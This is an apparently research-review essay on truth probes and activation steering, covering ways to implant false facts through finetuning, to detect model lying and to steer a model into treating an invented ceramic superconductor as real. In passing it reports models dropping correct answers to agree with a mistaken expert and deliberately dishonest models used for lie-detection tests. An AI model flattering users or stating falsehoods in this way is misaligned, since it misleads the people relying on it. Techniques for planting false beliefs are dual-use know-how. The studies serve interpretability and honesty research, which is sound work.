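All the implanted facts became more probable, but their consequences clearly became more probable only for the claim about mathematics. In the smaller model, consequences became more probable in all three cases, but unrelated statements also changed more. A model may therefore come to represent a claim as true without drawing the conclusions a person would. The test was small, with 20 statements of each kind per fact, and some consequences were weakly tied to the fact. For example, schools might update their lessons even if no new planet had been discovered.

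The claim about the planet also reveals a weakness in the probe. The probe gave the discovery a probability of 0.85 before the model was trained on any of the false documents, perhaps because the sentence resembled many true reports of discoveries. Someone who measured only the finetuned model would see 0.94 and might attribute all of that probability to the training.

Training on false facts also made simple true and false statements harder to distinguish. In the larger model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The author suspects that false facts in particular cause this, because training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change in the kind of text could be enough to shrink the gap.

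The post also reports that statements with very low or high starting probabilities changed most. This is compatible with the finding that improbable facts are harder to implant, because a statement's probability can rise a lot and still end low. The probability of the claims about cakes, for example, rose by 0.38 but ended below one half. Statements near 0 also have more room to rise, and random errors in the first measurement would create the same pattern, although the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

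### One truth direction or several

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. The five kinds were definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics, and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

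This helps anyone who wants a general truth probe, but the result for fiction complicates the planner's measurement. If the same direction marks statements as true about the world and true within a story, a high score for the ceramic could mean either that the model has assumed the claim or that it treats her list as science fiction. To tell which, she could move the claim into a document that isn't part of the story, such as the grid operator's catalogue.

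Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, a user claimed to be an expert and named an answer, and the model dropped its earlier answer to agree. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. In this second test, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked compliance with the instruction close to 1. The probes scored near 0.5, so they probably did neither consistently.

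A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so a general direction existed that the narrower training had failed to find. But after the researchers removed several general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for only one kind of truth. They conclude that both general and specialised directions exist. This explains why some studies report a single truth direction and others report many.

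Post-training changed the relation between these directions. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting agreement with a mistaken expert in the base versions of two Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistants made from them. Probes may therefore distinguish a claim from somebody's endorsement of it more easily in base models, although even an AUROC of 0.74 leaves many errors.

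### Claims that are neither true nor false

An ordinary probe scores every sentence on a single scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no basis for classifying a sentence as either. They tested 16 models, including base models and assistants, on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain.

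Some claims on the planner's list may belong in this third group. For example, whether cable will cost less than aluminium within five years depends on events that haven't happened yet. A probe whose only options are true and false will still return a number for such a claim, and a high number doesn't necessarily mean that the model has accepted it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe that sorts statements into three groups. It examines every token, not just the last, to find the few where the truth of the statement becomes clear. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that can't happen before the country's name. The probe distinguished the three groups better than older probes did and also worked better on new subjects. The directions it found for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

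The third signal may track something narrower than the model having no basis for a verdict. All the examples use made-up names, which a model could recognise as unfamiliar without assessing the claim, whereas the claim about the ceramic uses familiar words. The researchers suggest further tests with more natural examples, such as events from after a model's training data ends, which would be much closer to the planner's case.

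### What a model represents and what it answers

A model can represent whether a claim is true and still answer badly when asked about it. *Represented but misread* compared six base models with their post-trained versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true. Post-training largely corrected this by improving how the models used what they already represented.

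For judgements about whether a human or an AI wrote a text, post-training on average did the reverse. Probes could separate the two kinds of text, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news to a base model's usual finetuning data improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages, but the model ranked chat messages in the wrong order.

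The same study told models what share of the texts came from AI systems. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text came from an AI system should then rise by ln 16, or about 2.8, for every text. Base models changed their answers by less than this, and most post-trained models by more. Telling a base model how many authors are fabricators might similarly change its answers about an author too little.

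These results fit with Ying and colleagues' finding that post-training rearranges some truth directions. The truth of a plain statement can remain easy to find while its relation to other kinds of honesty changes. For the planner, asking a base model whether the ceramic works is a poor substitute for a probe, because the model may represent the answer well and still fail to give it.

### Truth and what people would say

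A deeper objection is that a truth probe might only learn to predict what people would say, since people write the training statements and supply the labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the report with the camera in the vault, calls such a reporter a human simulator and contrasts it with a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true. The two agree whenever people know the answer, so they agree on every statement a researcher can label with confidence.

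There is also reason to expect something like a human simulator. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and others, who argue from controlled experiments that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. Careful authors would produce this pattern, so on this account a model could acquire its truth direction by learning to recognise them, as Joshi and colleagues proposed for truthful answers.

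Sturgeon and colleagues have evidence that the truth probe was not simply detecting what Darwin would say. They trained another probe to separate the falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But two unrelated directions among thousands of dimensions will usually be nearly at right angles, and Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines predict poorly how well one probe will do another's task. Ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in their tests, compared with 98% for a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary. The comparison is worth repeating with that version.

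The reply also doesn't rule out a probe that ignores Darwin's opinions but follows those of present-day experts. The same problem applies to the quirky models, because Alice's answers are the ones any competent person would give. Nobody has written down most sums of two five-digit numbers, so the probe can't have relied on how often people state them, but it might have found what a careful person would calculate.

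A probe of careful opinion might still be good enough for the planner. If the model has inferred that an enthusiast wrote her list, careful people in the world it is predicting would doubt the ceramic, so the score should be low. If the model has assumed that the ceramic works, careful people in that world would eventually accept it, so the score should be high. Her probe has to ignore the author of her list, but it doesn't have to correct the experts. Correcting the experts matters for claims like those in Christiano's z, which may be true although no careful person would yet accept them.

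Researchers could build the weaker kind of probe by training it on true and false statements in documents by reliable and unreliable authors. They could train a second probe on the same activations to predict whether each author believes the statement. Since the two labels would often differ, the researchers could check that each probe tracks its own label and not the other. They would then apply both probes, without further training, to "the ceramic works" in the planner's list and in the catalogue. If a base model conditions on the text, the belief score should be high in the list and the truth score low in both places. If it assumes the claim, the truth score should be high in both.

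## Changing the model's internal state so that it treats a claim as true

A truth probe reads a model's activations and leaves them unchanged, but a researcher can also use the probe's direction to change them. The planner could give a base model her list and, as it processes the claim about the ceramic, shift its activations towards the values that true statements produce. She would not have to convince the model that a reliable person wrote the list. Researchers call this steering. In its simplest form,

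h′ = h + m·w

where h is the vector of activations at a token, w is the chosen direction and m is how far to move along it. Unlike a direct edit of the weights, the change disappears when she stops applying it.

Steering might change a continuation because the model now treats the claim as true, because it has inferred a different author, or just because it has become more likely to repeat what is in the text. The planner wants the first effect and has to rule out the other two.

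### Moving a false statement towards the true ones

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) steered two early base models, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. Their prompts listed statements about Spanish words, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and the model had to predict the last label. One false statement was that "uno" means "floor".

To find which activations affected the model's answer, the researchers first took activations from a prompt with the correct translation, "one", and swapped them one at a time into a prompt with the incorrect translation, "floor". One group of swaps that made TRUE more likely was at the end of the statement, in the early and middle layers. The researchers suspected that the model stores the statement's truth value there, so they steered at those tokens, in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B.

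The direction came from statements about other subjects, such as which country a city is in. They scaled it so that, by the probe's score, adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one. To measure the effect, let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. Then

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

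An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled steered false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true statements. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the opposite change in the same way. The table gives results for LLaMA-13B.

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
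| Cities, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and negated statements about cities, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Without steering, the model gave true statements a 77% probability of TRUE. At its strongest, steering made it give them a 92% probability of FALSE. Learning the direction from negated statements as well as plain ones probably helped, because a direction learned only from plain statements may partly represent how closely a city and a country are associated. In "Riga is not in Latvia", the city and country are closely associated, but the statement is false.

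Some of the change in the labels may come from making a statement seem expected rather than true. The direction in the last row of the table came from text without factual claims, which ended in either a very likely or a less likely word, but it still had a substantial effect on the labels. In LLaMA-2-13B, its effect on false statements was 0.68, not far below the 0.77 for the direction from plain statements about cities.

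Marks and Tegmark also point out that all their statements were uncontroversial, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Steering based on truth probes therefore has the same problem.

### From a premise to its consequences

Even a large change in the label would not show that the model had assumed the claim. If the ceramic works, then not every superconductor needs deep cold or enormous pressure, similar ceramics are more likely to work, and hospitals might eventually stop buying liquid helium to cool the magnets in their scanners. A model could write TRUE after the claim without predicting any of these consequences, because steering might affect only how it labels the statement. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) has the same limitation, since it also adds or removes truth directions and checks whether a yes-or-no verdict changes.

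The model's verdict can also fail to reflect a change in its internal state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gave models evidence about causes that went against common sense. The activations still indicated the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' yes-or-no answers were weak or misleading. The direction that revealed the supported answer could not be used to flip the verdict. If the planner steers the model toward the claim and it still calls the claim false, she should check the claim's consequences before concluding that steering failed.

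Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) come closest to checking consequences in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used premises with a conclusion that the premises either supported or contradicted. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in the northern winter support the conclusion that New York has its shortest days in December and contradict the conclusion that it has them in June.

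Researchers have tested whether a model takes a stated premise as true or relies on its own estimate of it, which is close to the planner's question. On school science questions, one probe of Llama 2 7B assigned an average probability of 92% to answers the premises supported when the premises were labelled correct, and 60% when they were labelled incorrect. Without premises, the probability was 50%. A model that relied only on its own estimate would have given the same answer under both labels, so the labels affected the result. In the last layers of another model, OLMo, post-training made the probe's output depend more on the text's assertions.

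The probes also responded to things that should not matter. For descriptions of pictures, the matching figures were 90%, 81% and 51%. Even when the text called "four children are playing in some water" incorrect, the probe could still rate it likely that the children were wet. Premises made of random characters changed the better probes' outputs about half as much as real premises did.

In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues then steered premises described as correct in the text towards false, and measured the conclusions along the same direction. Supported conclusions became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. If the added vector had only carried over to later tokens, both kinds should have moved the same way, so this is fairly good evidence that the model used the altered premise.

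But the largest change was only about ten percentage points, whereas stating the premises had raised the probe's estimate by about 40 points in the smaller model. The researchers also measured the effect only with a probe and did not look at what the model would write. Their sentences had no particular author, so the experiment can't show whether steering would still work when a text shows signs that its author made things up.

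### Steering the author

The vector's effect depends on where the planner adds it. If she adds a truth direction only to the claim's tokens, it might mark the claim as true. If she adds it to every token, including those of the answer, it might make the speaker more truthful, and a truthful speaker would tell her that the ceramic doesn't exist.

Steering of the second kind has had mixed results. Ying and colleagues changed a term that a layer adds at every token. Most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model slightly more truthful, but the general direction, which had worked as a probe across all of them, made it less truthful. A direction that measures truth well may therefore be a poor one for steering. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making dishonest Claude models honest in five settings. Finetuning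 on unrelated examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Steering towards honesty did worse than these simpler methods. Getting a model to say what it believes differs from getting it to suppose something, but the result is a reason to compare any steering method with a good prompt.

The planner might instead steer the model towards careful authors and let it draw its own conclusions about the ceramic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how such steering combines with the text. They mostly studied personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. A model saw N example answers in character and then had to say whether it would make a new statement. They model the log-odds that it answers in character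 as

b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds before any examples or steering, m is the steering strength, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the results. On this account, examples are evidence about the persona, and steering changes the persona's prior. The formula predicted the average behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct very well (a correlation of 0.98), including at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting it. It applies only to moderate steering, and in one other model steering had no clear effect.

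We can apply the same idea to the earlier example, in which 10% of authors are fabricators. Suppose steering towards careful authors divides the odds that an author is a fabricator by 100. The table shows what an ideal reader would then conclude.

| Unrelated claims in the list | Fabricator, unsteered | Fabricator, steered | Ceramic works, unsteered | Ceramic works, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
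| One | 85% | 5% | 8.5% | 48% |
| Two | 99.6% | 74% | 1.2% | 14% |
| Three | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Each further claim multiplies the odds that the author is a fabricator by about 50, so a list of three claims almost cancels the effect of the steering. Stronger steering could make up for that, but even if the probability of a careful author were 100%, the probability that the ceramic works would be only 50%. Steering the model toward a careful author can therefore make the list more credible without making the model assume that the claims are true.

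A 2024 study by Zhu and others, described by Schouten and colleagues, is further evidence that a model can represent a claim and somebody's belief in it separately. The study used short stories in which a character could be mistaken. Simple probes could detect both what the character believed and what was true in the story, and steering the model along the directions the probes found improved its answers about beliefs.

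A belief can also persist when the character changes. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used SDF to train copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use chatbots. One copy read that most users want to help others, and another read that most want to exploit others. The second copy trusted people less and sent them less money in a game. The researchers then limited how far the activations could drift from the model's usual assistant character, and separately steered directions related to emotions. The differences in belief and trust largely remained. I know of no study that steered only the author of a list and then checked the claims on it.

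### A direction for following the context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct texts that contradict known facts, such as one that names London as the capital of France, and finetuned it to follow or ignore each text as instructed.

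By swapping activations between the two versions of a prompt, they found that attention in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. They then searched layer 16 for a single direction u, of length 1, that carried the choice. To steer, they replaced whatever value the activations had along u with a fixed number c:

h′ = h − (u·h)·u + c·u

The model should answer London with c = 6 and Paris with c = −6. The prompt no longer included the instruction, and a question counted as correct only if both settings gave the intended answer. The finetuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the instruction and no steering.

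The direction also worked in models without this finetuning. The original assistant scored 73%. The base model scored 0% without worked examples, which the researchers attribute to its lack of training in following instructions, but with ten examples it did better with steering than with instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models. These results suggest that pre-training already produces something like a setting for how much to rely on the context.

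It is less clear what the setting changes. A model that answers "London" may have assumed that London is the capital, predicted what the author of such a text would say next, or copied the name of a city. Minder and colleagues found that steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when it had to work it out. For example, when asked for (5 + 1)/2, models did better if the text gave a false result for the whole expression than if it gave one only for 5 + 1. This looks more like repeating the text than assuming a claim, though models would score lower on harder questions in either case.

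One could distinguish these explanations using a text that reports a claim and then refutes it. For example, the text could say that a website claims the ceramic works and that three laboratories found it doesn't. With c = 6, a model that takes the whole text into account should deny that the ceramic works, while one that has become more willing to repeat claims might say that it does.

Even a reliable setting of this kind might be too coarse for the planner. She wants the model to take the ceramic from her prompt but the costs, construction times and planning rules from its training. If the setting makes the model rely on the prompt for everything, the model may accept the retired electrician along with the ceramic. Minder and colleagues list questions that need information from both sources as future work.

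### Removing attention heads that copy

A model may also write "ceramic" in a later document just because the word appeared earlier. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information forward from earlier tokens. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found heads that copy false information from the prompt.

Researchers gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as sports and then ask about beet. To get a provisional answer after each layer, they decoded the activations as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, the two accuracies usually diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy with wrong examples fell through the remaining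 layers.

Halawi and colleagues then picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier items of the same kind, such as the labels of other vegetables when the item was beet. Setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, and accuracy dropped little when the examples were right. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the heads seem to have a similar effect in other tasks.

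This intervention changes how strongly earlier labels influence the answer. It doesn't indicate to the model that the labels are wrong, and it would not help the planner get the model to accept a false claim. She can use it to check for repetition. If "ceramic" disappears from the later document when she removes the copying heads, but its less obvious consequences remain, copying probably produced the word but not the consequences.

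She would have to find the right heads for her own prompts, because these heads copied labels in lists of examples. A model also has to bring information forward from earlier in the prompt when it uses a premise legitimately, so she should first check that it can still use an ordinary, well-sourced claim with the heads removed. Zeroing a head can disturb the model, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing its output with its average value.

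### A test with the ceramic and the battery

The planner could combine these methods in one test, which no known study has run. The test would use a list in which one author makes two unrelated claims, that a cheap battery never wears out and that the ceramic works. The battery claim comes first because a language model processes text from left to right, so steering the model at the ceramic claim can't change its activations at the battery claim.

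She adds a truth direction in the middle layers, only at the end of the claim about the ceramic. She takes the direction from the truth probe proposed earlier, trained on both reliable and unreliable authors, and sets its strength using other claims. As before, the grid operator's catalogue follows the list, and she compares the probabilities that the model gives to "ceramic" and "aluminium" as the cable material. A battery maker's catalogue serves the same purpose for the other claim.

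With 10% fabricators, an ideal reader's probabilities would depend on what the steering had changed:

| What the steering changed | Ceramic works | Battery never wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The claim about the ceramic | 100% | 8.5% |
| The author, now certainly careful | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the probability of the battery claim rises to 8.5%, as it did earlier when a laboratory verified the ceramic. A real model won't match these figures, but the pattern can help show how steering works at any strength. The probabilities of the two claims should rise together if steering works through the author, but the ceramic claim's should rise much further than the battery claim's if steering works through the claim.

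The catalogue alone can't rule out repetition, so the planner also needs consequences that aren't in it. She could add the start of a hospital's guide to buying scanners and see whether the model now predicts less use of liquid helium. She should include facts that ought to stay the same, such as the price of wheat, and several kinds of consequence, because one can change without another. In Kumar and colleagues' game, the copies trained on helpful and exploitative users predicted nearly the same return, about $15, from a chatbot user with a fair record, but one sent about $8.60 and the other $3.70.

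Some of the questions should be about what caused the discovery. If the model predicts new cables but rates similar ceramics as no more promising than before, the steering has acted like an intervention on the claim, but she needs to condition on it.

She then repeats every question under other conditions:

- **No steering.** This shows what the model infers from the list by itself.
- **A random direction of the same length.** *The Confidence Manifold* used such a control on 617 questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a random direction changed Qwen2-7B's accuracy by −0.8 percentage points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, neither clearly different from zero.
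- **A claim already known to be true.** Some copper-based ceramics do conduct without resistance when liquid nitrogen cools them. If the model can't work out the consequences of this claim without steering, its failure with the new ceramic says little about steering.
- **A written description of a world where the ceramic exists.** In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, such a prompt was often enough for a large assistant to use a false fact without being asked about it.

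The planner also has to read some of the continuations. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example of a steered Llama model repeating one sentence about a dozen times. A model repeating itself like this might fill every line of the catalogue with "ceramic", which would look like success if she only counted the word.
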